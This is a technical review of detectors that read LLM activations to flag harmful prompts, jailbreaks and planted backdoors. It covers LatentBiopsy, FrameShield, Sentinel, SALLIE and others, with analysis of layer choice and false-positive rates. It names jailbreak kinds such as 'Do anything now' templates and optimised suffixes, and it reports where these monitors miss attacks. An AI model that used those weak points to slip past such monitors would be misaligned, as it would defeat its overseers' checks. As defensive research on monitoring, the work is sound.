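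In Qwen3.5, using rounded figures, benign prompts have an average angle of 1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and a typical harmful prompt has an angle of 1.80. The harmful prompt is (1.80 − 1.17) / 0.27 = 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average, so its score is ½ × 2.33² − 0.39 = 2.33. A prompt exactly at the benign average scores −0.39. A prompt with an angle of 0.54, equally far below the average, would also score 2.33 because the formula squares the deviation.

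Because the harmful angles lie so close together, the AUROC could be high while the TPR at 1% FPR is very low. If the benign angles were exactly normally distributed, about 2% of them would be more than 2.33 standard deviations from the average, and the AUROC would be about 0.98. But a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts would lie at 2.58 standard deviations, an angle of 1.87. Hardly any harmful prompts would reach it, because their angles cluster within about 0.03 of 1.80.

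The real angles don't follow the curve that closely, and the paper doesn't report the TPR at 1% FPR. It reports that on the Qwen3.5 chat model, 89.9% of flagged prompts were harmful when the threshold caught 90% of the harmful ones. With 520 harmful and 520 ordinary prompts, that means about 53 false alarms, or 10% of the ordinary prompts.

### Opposite orientations and the sign of the component

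Harmful prompts made a larger angle with the component than benign prompts did in the Qwen3.5 models, but a smaller one in the Qwen2.5 models. Llorente-Saguer calls the cause an open question and concludes that a detector should score deviations in both directions, since nobody can know in advance whether the angle will be larger or smaller.

The reversal may come only from the choice of sign for the principal component. The vectors *c* and −*c* describe the component equally well, and the software that computes it returns one of them. Using the opposite sign turns every angle *θ* into π − *θ*. For Qwen3.5, the benign angle would change from 1.17 to 1.97 and the harmful angle from 1.80 to 1.34. These are close to the 1.82 and 1.36 of the base Qwen2.5 model, and harmful prompts would then have the smaller angle in both families. The paper gives no rule for choosing the sign. The choice doesn't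 affect the anomaly score, because changing the sign leaves the size of every deviation the same.

### How LatentBiopsy's layer was chosen

Llorente-Saguer chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the same harmful prompts used for the final results, so the reported figures are slightly optimistic. He argues the effect is small because the best and worst layers of each model differed by less than 0.08 in AUROC, and every layer scored above 0.88.

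The worst layer can make three times as many ranking errors as the best, since an AUROC of 0.88 means that 12% of the harmful-benign pairs are in the wrong order, and one of 0.96 means that 4% are. The selected layer was 20 in five of the six models, at a relative depth of 0.83. This is later than the layers that worked best for supervised probes reading the last token of similar models.

### The punctuation confound

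A flat curve across layers could mean that models represent harm at every depth, or that the harmful and harmless test prompts differ in some way that is visible from the first layer. For example, AdvBench prompts end in full stops and most Alpaca prompts don't. Llorente-Saguer found that closing punctuation alone separated the two sets almost perfectly, so he removed it in his April 2026 paper, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature*.

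The April paper reports no closing punctuation in XSTest, although many of its prompts are questions, so the paper's punctuation counts may not be exact. The confound would be just as serious if AdvBench were the set without full stops, because it only requires the two sets to end differently.

LatentBiopsy reads the final token of the prompt, where closing punctuation would have the greatest effect, and the March paper doesn't mention removing punctuation. Its results may therefore partly reflect full stops. Neither paper tests this inference, but it would make several of the results easier to explain. If every harmful prompt ended in the same token, their vectors would probably be alike, which fits the finding that their angles spread only about a tenth to a fifth as widely as those of benign prompts. A closing token can be detected at every layer, which fits both the high AUROC throughout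 the model and the perfect separation from XSTest. Its effect would also survive abliteration, which doesn't target punctuation. The narrow sentence pattern that AdvBench prompts share would have some of the same effects.

The April paper reports anomaly scores for the same two model families on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts without closing punctuation. The table compares their AUROCs with LatentBiopsy's.

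| Model | LatentBiopsy, last token | Angle to benign average, max pooling | Projection on leading component, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, base | 0.964 | 0.582 | 0.646 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, chat | 0.950 | 0.625 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, abliterated | 0.952 | 0.643 | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, base | 0.959 | 0.546 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, chat | 0.942 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, abliterated | 0.937 | 0.617 | 0.577 |

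The drop is large, but punctuation may not explain all of it, because the later scores also use max pooling instead of the last token, a different formula and, in most cases, a different layer. Max pooling alone could hurt an anomaly score. Isolating the effect of punctuation would require rerunning LatentBiopsy at the last token with the punctuation removed and everything else the same.

The later results also slightly overstate how well the anomaly scores work, because Llorente-Saguer reversed the sign of any score that ranked harmful prompts below benign ones. A developer without harmful examples could not do this. Even with this advantage, no anomaly score reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the whole test set, and in seven of the 12 models, projecting onto a single random direction gave a higher AUROC than the angle to the benign average.

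In the same experiment, Llorente-Saguer trained a direction for the angular score on labelled prompts, starting from the benign average. The trained direction ended up only about 21° from that starting point on average, but it raised the average AUROC over the 12 models from 0.61 to 0.96, with the same vectors at the same layers. An angular score could therefore detect harmful prompts at those layers, but the benign prompts alone weren't enough to find the direction to measure from.

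### Harm in high-variance or low-variance directions

LatentBiopsy depends on harm appearing in a direction where benign prompts vary a lot. In one test of a two-component version, Llorente-Saguer kept only the dimensions in which benign prompts varied most. AUROC was highest with ten dimensions, about 1% of the total, and fell as he added more.

His April paper suggests the opposite. With max pooling and no closing punctuation, the supervised harm direction lay on average 82° from the leading principal component of the benign prompts. The component therefore contains only about 2% of the harm direction's squared length, which helps explain why projecting onto the component worked so poorly. Min, Pham and Sun also found the clearest anomalies in dimensions where benign prompts vary little.

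If low-variance directions best reveal jailbreak attempts, a subspace residual or a Mahalanobis distance should detect them better than LatentBiopsy's angle. The disagreement may arise because the last tokens of ordinary requests vary greatly, so differences in closing words or punctuation may create high-variance directions at that position.

### FrameShield

The FrameShield detector applies the subspace residual to a representation derived from the activations. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built it in *Hiding in Plain Text* to find jailbreak prompts that keep a harmful goal and change only how the request is presented. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts to vary either the goal or the framing while keeping the other fixed. They then trained a small network on pairs of these prompts to split an activation into a goal vector and a framing vector.

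FrameShield fits its benign reference to the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales them to have a variance of 1 in every direction, then removes the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variance. The score is the squared length of what remains. If the benign vectors are roughly normally distributed, this score follows a chi-squared distribution, and the researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of benign prompts should exceed it. With 100 directions left, benign scores would average 100 and the threshold would be about 124. An otherwise typical prompt could exceed it if its vector were shifted by five standard deviations in one direction or by half a standard deviation in all 100.

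One version reads the final layer. Another chooses a layer from the second half of the model based on how far apart the average scores of harmful and benign calibration prompts are, relative to the spread of the scores. The table gives both versions' accuracy on the researchers' own set of rewritten prompts.

| Model | Final layer | Calibrated layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.80 |
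| Vicuna 7B | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The calibrated layer was more accurate than the final layer in six of the eight models, and on Llama 2 the final layer was little better than guessing. This is fairly good evidence that the final layer is a poor default for this score. The search left out the first half of each model, so it doesn't show that middle layers are best.

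Farzam and colleagues think the calibrated layer did worse on Llama 3 and Mistral because the network that separates goal from framing failed to train well on some layers. If so, the best layer depends partly on how easily that network learns. They found that it generally trained faster on layers near the output.

FrameShield uses harmful prompts to train its network and choose the layer, so only its last step is anomaly detection. A developer with harmful examples for calibration could also train a supervised probe on them, which would be a natural comparison. The accuracy figures come from prompts made in the same way as the training data, and accuracy may be lower on jailbreaks that people write themselves.

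### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* scores what each layer adds to the last token's vector, instead of the vector itself. Min, Pham and Sun calibrate it on 200 benign prompts. For each layer ℓ it computes

*δ*_ℓ = *h*_ℓ₊₁ − *h*_ℓ

where *h*_ℓ is the last token's activation at layer ℓ. Subtracting removes everything that earlier layers had already put into the vector, so the growth in length matters less. A diagonal Mahalanobis distance then measures how unusual the change is:

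*s*_ℓ = √( Σᵢ ((*δ*_ℓ,ᵢ − *μ*_ℓ,ᵢ) / *σ*_ℓ,ᵢ)² )

The detector converts each layer's distance into standard deviations from its benign average. The models tested have 28 to 48 layers, so each prompt gives only 28 to 48 numbers, and 200 prompts are enough to estimate their covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The final score is a second Mahalanobis distance, computed over these numbers.

The table gives the AUROC of the final score on jailbreak prompts and plain harmful requests. The last column lists the layers, counted from zero, where the individual distances deviated most.

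| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B | Layers with the largest deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" templates | 0.927 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0–5 |
| Optimised suffixes | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0–5 |
| Softer role play | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.979 | 3–12 |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 | 12–23 |

For plain requests, the largest deviations came from roughly the layers where supervised probes on the last token often work best. For the more blatant jailbreaks, they came from the first few layers. The paper attributes this to unusual strings and phrases that disturb the model's early processing. Early layers may just be good at detecting odd text. The tests included harmful requests without a jailbreak but no harmless requests inside a jailbreak template, so they can't show whether the early layers respond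 to harm at all. An attack written in ordinary prose might not disturb those layers.

The formula may also favour early layers when the detector reads a template token. The final template token starts as the same vector in every prompt, and in the first layers the changes to it may differ very little between benign prompts. Dividing by a small standard deviation turns a slight difference into a large score. A Euclidean distance on the same vectors would probably not peak in those layers.

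Min, Pham and Sun also tested backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during fine-tuning and sets off with a trigger phrase. They divided each model into three equal parts. Each cell below gives the average AUROC of the single-layer distances in one part, followed by the number of the 14 backdoors whose best layer was in that part.

| Model (layers) | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
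| Llama 3 8B (32) | 0.675 / 3 | 0.807 / 7 | 0.821 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 0.605 / 0 | 0.794 / 5 | 0.892 / 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42) | 0.518 / 0 | 0.827 / 3 | 0.955 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (48) | 0.580 / 0 | 0.722 / 4 | 0.872 / 10 |

The best single layer ranged from layer 3 in Llama 3 to layer 45 in the larger Qwen model. In Llama 3 alone, it ranged from layer 3 to layer 29, depending on the backdoor. The same formula at the same token worked best at early layers for blatant jailbreaks, middle layers for plain harmful requests and mostly late layers for backdoors. A developer who chose a layer by testing only one kind of attack could miss the others.

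A fixed layer did fail in this way. The researchers compared the full detector with a version that used only the third layer from the end. On Qwen2.5 7B, an average of 14.2% of backdoor attacks got past the single-layer version, compared with 0.9% for the full detector. For one backdoor whose signal peaked in the middle of the model, 70% got past the single-layer version. On Gemma 2, where the backdoor signal reliably appeared in late layers, the single layer did slightly better, at 0.1% against 0.7%. Combining layers can also dilute a strong signal. One backdoor in Llama 3 succeeded 30% of the time against the full detector and 0.5% of the time against the single layer.

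The detector's threshold was meant to flag 10% of benign prompts, but it flagged between 13% and 22% of them in the jailbreak tests, even though the researchers had scored each of the 200 calibration prompts against a reference fitted on the other 199. They attribute the extra false alarms to the small calibration set. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate would be even less reliable, since it would depend on the two highest-scoring calibration prompts.

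## Choosing a layer and position, or combining several

The best layer and token position depend on the model, the score and the kind of attack, so developers can't copy a layer number from a paper. They have to search for the best combination on their own model, or build a detector that uses several.

### A selection procedure

The search takes little computing, because one pass of the model over a prompt produces the vectors at every layer and position. Most of the work goes into the prompts:

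1. Match the benign prompts to the harmful ones in length, sentence form and closing punctuation, and run all of them through the same chat template. If the harmful set includes jailbreak templates, put harmless requests inside those templates too.
2. Divide the prompts into one set for fitting the detectors, one for choosing the reading point and one for the final test. Keep variants of the same request in the same set, as Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, do with XSTest's paired safe and unsafe prompts.
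3. Save at least one jailbreak method and one benign collection for the final test alone.
4. Fit the same kind of detector at every candidate layer and position. An anomaly score needs a separate benign reference at each.
5. Compare the candidates by TPR at a false-positive rate that the service can tolerate. If several are about equally good, take one from the middle of a run of good layers.
6. Test the chosen reading point once, and publish its result alongside those of the neighbouring layers and the other positions.

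Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a real peak in detection performance should usually extend over several layers. A layer that does very well between two poor ones probably did so by chance. The comparison should also measure detection, not the effect on the model's replies that Arditi and colleagues used to pick their refusal direction.

### Sampling error and 160 candidates

A model with 32 layers and five template positions has 160 candidate reading points. Suppose a developer compares them on 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of *A*, measured on *n*₁ harmful and *n*₀ benign prompts, is

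SE = √{ [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀) }

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). With *A* = 0.95, *Q*₁ is 0.905 and *Q*₂ is 0.926, so the standard error is √(1.292 / 2,500), or about 0.023. With 500 prompts of each kind it falls to 0.007.

The errors at two layers are correlated because both layers process the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their AUROCs would have a standard error of about 0.014, compared with 0.032 if the errors were independent. A gap of 0.01 is less than one standard error in either case, so it is weak evidence that one layer is better.

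The best-scoring candidate's measured AUROC is also too high. If all 160 candidates had a true AUROC of 0.95 and independent errors, the highest measured AUROC would typically be about 0.98 or 0.99. Correlation between neighbouring layers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the final test needs new prompts. Searching every fourth layer at two positions would leave only 16 candidates, with fewer chances for one to score high by luck.

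Estimating TPR at 1% FPR takes even more data. With 50 benign prompts, one false alarm is an FPR of 2%. With 1,000, the threshold flags ten, and its actual FPR on new prompts will typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%. A TPR of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.057 with 50 harmful prompts and 0.018 with 500. A developer with only a few hundred prompts can compare layers at 5% FPR instead, but should expect the ranking to change somewhat at 1%.

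### Why benign prompts alone can't choose the layer

An anomaly score can be fitted on benign prompts alone, but their scores may not show which layer to use. Suppose benign scores follow the same normal distribution at layers 10 and 20, so that a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of benign prompts at both. If harmful prompts' scores are shifted up by three standard deviations at layer 10 but not at all at layer 20, the detector catches about 75% of harmful prompts at layer 10 and 1% at layer 20.

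A developer can still use benign prompts to rule out some layers, by fitting the reference on half of them and counting how many of the other half exceed the threshold. If a threshold meant to flag 1% flags 6% of new benign prompts, the reference at that layer is too unstable. Scores that rise with prompt length are another warning sign.

The developer needs some harmful examples to choose among the remaining layers, as FrameShield does for its calibrated layer. The choice will favour layers that detect the kinds of attack in those examples. Alternatively, the developer can combine the layers without ranking them, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* does.

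### Probes that learn the form of the request

Matching prompts carefully may matter more than choosing the layer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last token's vector in the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they had trained on, but missed most of the harmful requests in other datasets. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and the harmful questions of BeaverTailsEval, caught 41.7% of the prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. When the harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions instead, it caught 15.2% and 7.5%.

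Wang and colleagues suspected that the classifiers had learned the form of the requests instead of their harmfulness, and ran several controls:

- A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using the language model at all, had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on the original datasets.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers should have called these prompts benign, but did so for only 8% to 37% of them.
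- GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions to change their instruction-like form. The classifiers now called 83% to 100% of them benign.
- On XSTest's harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, the false-positive rate was 40% to 80%.

The failure hardly depended on the layer. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the training datasets, then the percentage of AdvBench prompts caught.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
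|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2 / 24.0 | 99.7 / 38.4 | 99.6 / 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9 / 23.3 | 99.6 / 31.7 | 99.5 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1 / 32.5 | 99.9 / 46.0 | 99.6 / 43.4 |

The middle layer did better than the last layer on AdvBench in two models and worse in the third. These differences are small compared with the drop of more than 50 points when the dataset changed. Other kinds of classifier also classified the harmless rewrites as harmful, and classifiers on base models generalised about as badly as those on chat models.

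Wang and colleagues conclude that current probes give a false sense of security. Their experiment shows that a probe can score nearly 100% without learning what harm is, but not that probes can't learn it. Alpaca mostly consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so a classifier could separate them on that alone. It would then call AdvBench's commands benign, as the probes did. Doda's probes, whose training pairs matched in sentence structure, caught nearly all of AdvBench. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at one threshold rather than AUROC, so some of the loss on new datasets may come from a threshold that no longer fits, as with Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes.

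When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, more often than the classifiers did.

### What combining layers adds

Sim and Park measured how much a detector gains from using every layer instead of the best one. They read the final prompt token, with the chat template applied, in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from seven safety benchmarks, including XSTest, ToxicChat and the jailbreak collection WildJailbreak. The single-layer baseline was a linear probe at the layer that did best on held-out training prompts.

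The simplest combination fits a linear probe at each layer and feeds the probes' scores *m*₁, …, *m*_L into a second classifier:

*p* = σ(Σ *w*_ℓ*m*_ℓ + *b*)

σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and the weights *w*_ℓ determine how much each layer counts. A second version replaces each probe with the difference between the average safe and unsafe vectors. Sim and Park's Geometry-Lite computes three scores per layer and summarises how they vary across layers in 39 numbers. The last column of the table gives the average AUROC on a benchmark that the detector was not trained on.

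| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 3% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | AUROC, unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.564 | 0.686 | 0.842 |
| Averages from all layers | 0.911 | 0.466 | 0.574 | 0.889 |
| Probes from all layers | 0.954 | 0.641 | 0.747 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.898 |

Combining the probes raised the AUROC by only 0.013, but it caught six more of every 100 harmful prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. That AUROC gain was larger than the gain from choosing a layer, since a probe at the final layer already averaged 0.933, only 0.008 below the best layer. Using many layers isn't enough on its own, because the combined averages did worse than the best single probe on familiar benchmarks, though better on unseen ones.

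Sim and Park also tested which of Geometry-Lite's summaries mattered. The 21 that describe how far a prompt lies on the unsafe side, and at how many layers, reached an AUROC of 0.954 on their own. The six that measure movement from one layer to the next reached only 0.900, and adding them to the 21 barely helped. So the useful evidence is mainly that a prompt looks harmful at many layers.

On the three hardest benchmarks, each tested with a detector trained only on the other six, the distances to the class averages did best alone, with a TPR of 0.375 at 5% FPR, compared with 0.291 for the full Geometry-Lite. The trained boundaries separated the classes far more sharply on the training benchmarks, but they kept only 31% of that separation on the new ones, while the distances kept 95% of theirs. A developer who expects unfamiliar attacks may therefore prefer the distances, even though a test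 on familiar prompts would favour the trained boundaries.

### Which layers to combine

Instead of using every layer, a detector can use a few that make different mistakes. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, found that detection failed at different depths for different disguises. In Qwen3-4B, probes in the early layers recognised a harmful prompt that opened by calling itself fictional, but probes in the last layers mostly missed it. Their detector, Sentinel, chooses layers in four steps:

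1. It trains a small neural network on the last token's vector at every layer, and drops the layers with a low AUROC.
2. It records how often each remaining layer catches harmful prompts under each of a set of disguises, which gives the layer a profile.
3. Starting with the best layer, it adds another only if its profile differs enough from those of all the layers already chosen.
4. It joins the vectors of the chosen layers end to end and trains one final classifier on them.

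The combined detector uses layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, and between five and eight layers of other models. Swapping in a group of layers with similar profiles lowered accuracy only from 0.932 to 0.903, so the exact choice wasn't critical. Liu and colleagues report 91.2% accuracy on a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 66.5% to 71.8% for three other detectors that use a model's internal values. They also report that a single-layer detector was much easier to evade than the combined one.

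On a mixed set of toxic and neutral texts, the Llama version of Liu and colleagues' detector scored no better than flagging every text would have. Its accuracy of 0.843, precision of 0.849 and recall of 0.991 imply that about 84% of the texts were toxic and that it flagged about 95% of the neutral ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, the six versions of the detector caught only 5% to 26% of the toxic texts. The training data probably explains much of this, because it consisted of sexual image descriptions and cheerful scenes of home life. Liu and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the best single layer on the same test sets, so the benefit of fusion is unclear.

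*SALLIE* uses a block of neighbouring layers, which its developers define by relative depth. At each layer, it finds the *k* stored prompts whose last-token vectors are most similar to the new one. The layer's score is the share of them that are malicious, and the final score is the average over the block *B*:

*s* = (1/|*B*|) Σ (malicious neighbours at layer ℓ) / *k*, summed over the layers ℓ in *B*

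A block from 25% to 75% of the depth covers about 16 layers of a 32-layer model. With *k* = 5, a single layer can give only six scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while the average of 16 layers can take 81 values. The finer scale makes it much easier to set a threshold for a low false-alarm rate.

The best block still varied by model and input type. For text prompts, the developers' search selected the first half of Gemma 3 4B and Phi-3.5 but the second half of SmolVLM2. For images, it selected the second half of Gemma 3. The developers also tried reusing one block and one *k* across models and adjusting only the threshold. On text, this gave an F1 of 0.86 for Gemma 3 and 0.73 for Phi-3.5, compared with 0.85 and 0.79 after a full search for each model. On Gemma 4, which was not used to choose the block, adjusting the threshold raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.79. A block can therefore be reused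 on another model, but the threshold usually needs to be adjusted.

Even a threshold fitted to the same model may produce more false positives on new data. The developers chose thresholds that allowed at most 0.1% false positives on a validation set with more than 15,000 benign examples. On the test set, the false positive rate for text was 0.5% with Phi-3.5 and 6% with Gemma 3, where most of the false positives came from two sources of harmless text.

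Averaging over tokens usually made these detectors worse. On one set of disguised prompts, mean pooling lowered Liu and colleagues' accuracy by about 0.6, to 0.332. In *SALLIE*, the last token gave a higher F1 in three of four combinations of model and input type, and mean pooling flagged more than 80% of harmless text prompts on both models. Mean pooling did better only for images on Gemma 3, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.83 for the last token. It also caught about three-quarters of one set of attacks written into images, all of which the last-token version missed.

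### Learned weights over the whole grid

A detector can also learn which layers and tokens to use. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, use the vectors from every layer and token. They first reduce the token vectors at each layer to one summary vector, then reduce the layer summaries to a single vector for a linear classifier. They compare three ways of doing this: plain pooling, a learned weighted average, and a larger attention network that mixes information across the vectors before pooling.

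The weighted average is a form of attention pooling that passes each vector's score through the tanh function before turning the scores into weights:

*s*ᵢ = tanh(*w* · *x*ᵢ)

Each layer has its own *w* to weight its tokens, and another *w* weights the layers. The table gives F1 on Llama-3.2-3B. The last column gives F1 on ToxicChat after training the detector on WildGuardMix, a large set of plain requests and jailbreaks.

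| Aggregation | Trained numbers | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Learned weighted average | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Attention network | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

Learned weights clearly beat fixed pooling, and the attention network nearly matched WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model that reached 88.9 on WildGuardMix. But all three versions lost 12 to 20 points of F1 on a new dataset, so using the whole grid doesn't solve the problem Wang and colleagues describe.

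The safety tests don't include a probe at a single selected layer of the same model, so they can't show how much the grid adds. The sentiment tests do include a detector that cuts the model off at one chosen layer. It was slightly better than the attention network on two datasets (95.8% against 95.2% and 95.9% against 95.4%) and worse on the third, which covers several emotions (82.2% against 87.7%).

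Meyoyan and Del Corro found that, for toxic prompts, the weights in the weighted average were spread over layers 17 to 28, and they take this as evidence that no single layer is enough. However, tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no vector can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. With 29 layer summaries, no layer can get more than 21% of the total weight, however useful it is. The same limit applies to tokens, so a 20-token request in a 4,000-token prompt can get at most 3.6% of the weight. This version would therefore probably struggle with long prompts.

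### The residual stream or the MLP output

All these detectors read the residual stream. In a post submitted to LessWrong, David Cappelli argues that they should instead read a layer's MLP output before the layer adds it to the stream. He measured separation as 1 − cos(harmful average, benign average). At layer 16 of Phi-3 Mini, the separation was 0.063 in the residual stream and 0.392 in the MLP output, 6.2 times as much. In five other models, the separation was 2.0 to 3.9 times as large in the MLP output, at layers 44% to 69% of the way through the model. He argues that other signals in the residual stream obscure the MLP's.

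This measure can change even when a detector works no better or worse. Suppose the harmful and benign averages in the residual stream are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, so the separation is 0.02. If the shared first entry shrinks from 10 to 1, as it might in a vector that leaves out what earlier layers wrote, the cosine is 0 and the separation is 1. The distance between the averages is 2 in both cases, and a linear probe that uses the second entry does equally well. The larger separation could help a score that compares angles, but it doesn't show that the residual stream lacks the evidence a detector needs.

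The claim also rests on little data. The script in the post uses eight harmful and eight benign prompts by default and reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the comparison. It reads the last token without a chat template, and six of the benign prompts end in a question mark, compared with three of the harmful ones. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against text written with heavy help from a language model. Cappelli says AI helped with the draft but the data and code are original.

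Better experiments only partly support the idea that the choice of component matters. Sim and Park's single-layer probes on the residual stream had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 in every model, which leaves little room for a large improvement and contradicts Cappelli's claim that the layer output is the worst place to look. Kadali and Papalexakis found that the choice of component matters in GPT-J, but they used a different method and didn't test the MLP output. A fair comparison would fit the same probe to each component, at every layer and on the same prompts, and report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

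### Cost, memory and data

One vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and five take 41 kilobytes. Storing the vectors for every layer and token of a 1,000-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes about 262 megabytes. A detector can avoid storing them all by summarising each layer's token vectors as soon as the model has computed them and keeping only the summaries.

The times in the table come from different models and hardware, so only large differences mean anything.

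| Detector | Vectors used per prompt | Labelled examples for fitting | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentBiopsy | 1 | 200 benign, plus harmful ones to choose the layer | 0.43 ms extra |
| Sentinel | 5–8 | 2,000 | About 50 ms |
| *SALLIE* | 6–17 | About 65,000, plus 20,000 for validation | 217–712 ms for 1,000 tokens of text, including the model's own pass |
| Weighted average over the grid | Every token at 29 depths | About 10,000 to 89,000 in each full dataset | 4.5 ms extra |
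| Attention network over the grid | Every token at 29 depths | The same | 13.8 ms extra |

Nearest-neighbour scores need the most storage, because the detector has to keep a vector for each reference prompt. *SALLIE* reduces each vector to 512 numbers for text on Phi-3.5, but 65,000 of these at each of 16 layers still take about 2 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Even the slowest grid detector adds much less time and memory than a separate safety model. Adding Llama Guard 3 to Llama-3.2-3B raised the time per prompt from 26 to 123 milliseconds and the peak memory from 6.5 to 22.8 gigabytes. The attention network raised them to 40 milliseconds and 7.0 gigabytes.

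Data is therefore a larger constraint than computing. Meyoyan and Del Corro don't know how few examples their detectors need, and their smallest dataset had 7,000. A developer with a few hundred labelled prompts can fit a linear probe at one layer and position, and can probably also combine probe scores across layers, since that adds only one weight per layer. The classifier that combines the scores should be trained on prompts that the layer probes didn't train on, because the probes will look too accurate on their own training data.

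Reading one layer and token position is enough when the traffic resembles the prompts used to fit the detector, neighbouring layers do about as well, and the service can accept a few more missed attacks. If that layer is in the middle of the model, the service can also stop a harmful prompt before computing the remaining layers. Combining several layers is better when attacks may be detectable at different depths, or when the developer has no harmful examples to use in choosing one layer.

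A developer can check which case applies by taking the held-out jailbreaks that the chosen layer missed and counting how many the other layers catch. The layers' scores need to be combined and given one threshold, because false alarms accumulate when each layer has its own. If each of 32 layers had a 1% false-alarm rate and their false alarms were independent, a detector that flagged a prompt whenever any layer did would flag 28% of benign prompts.
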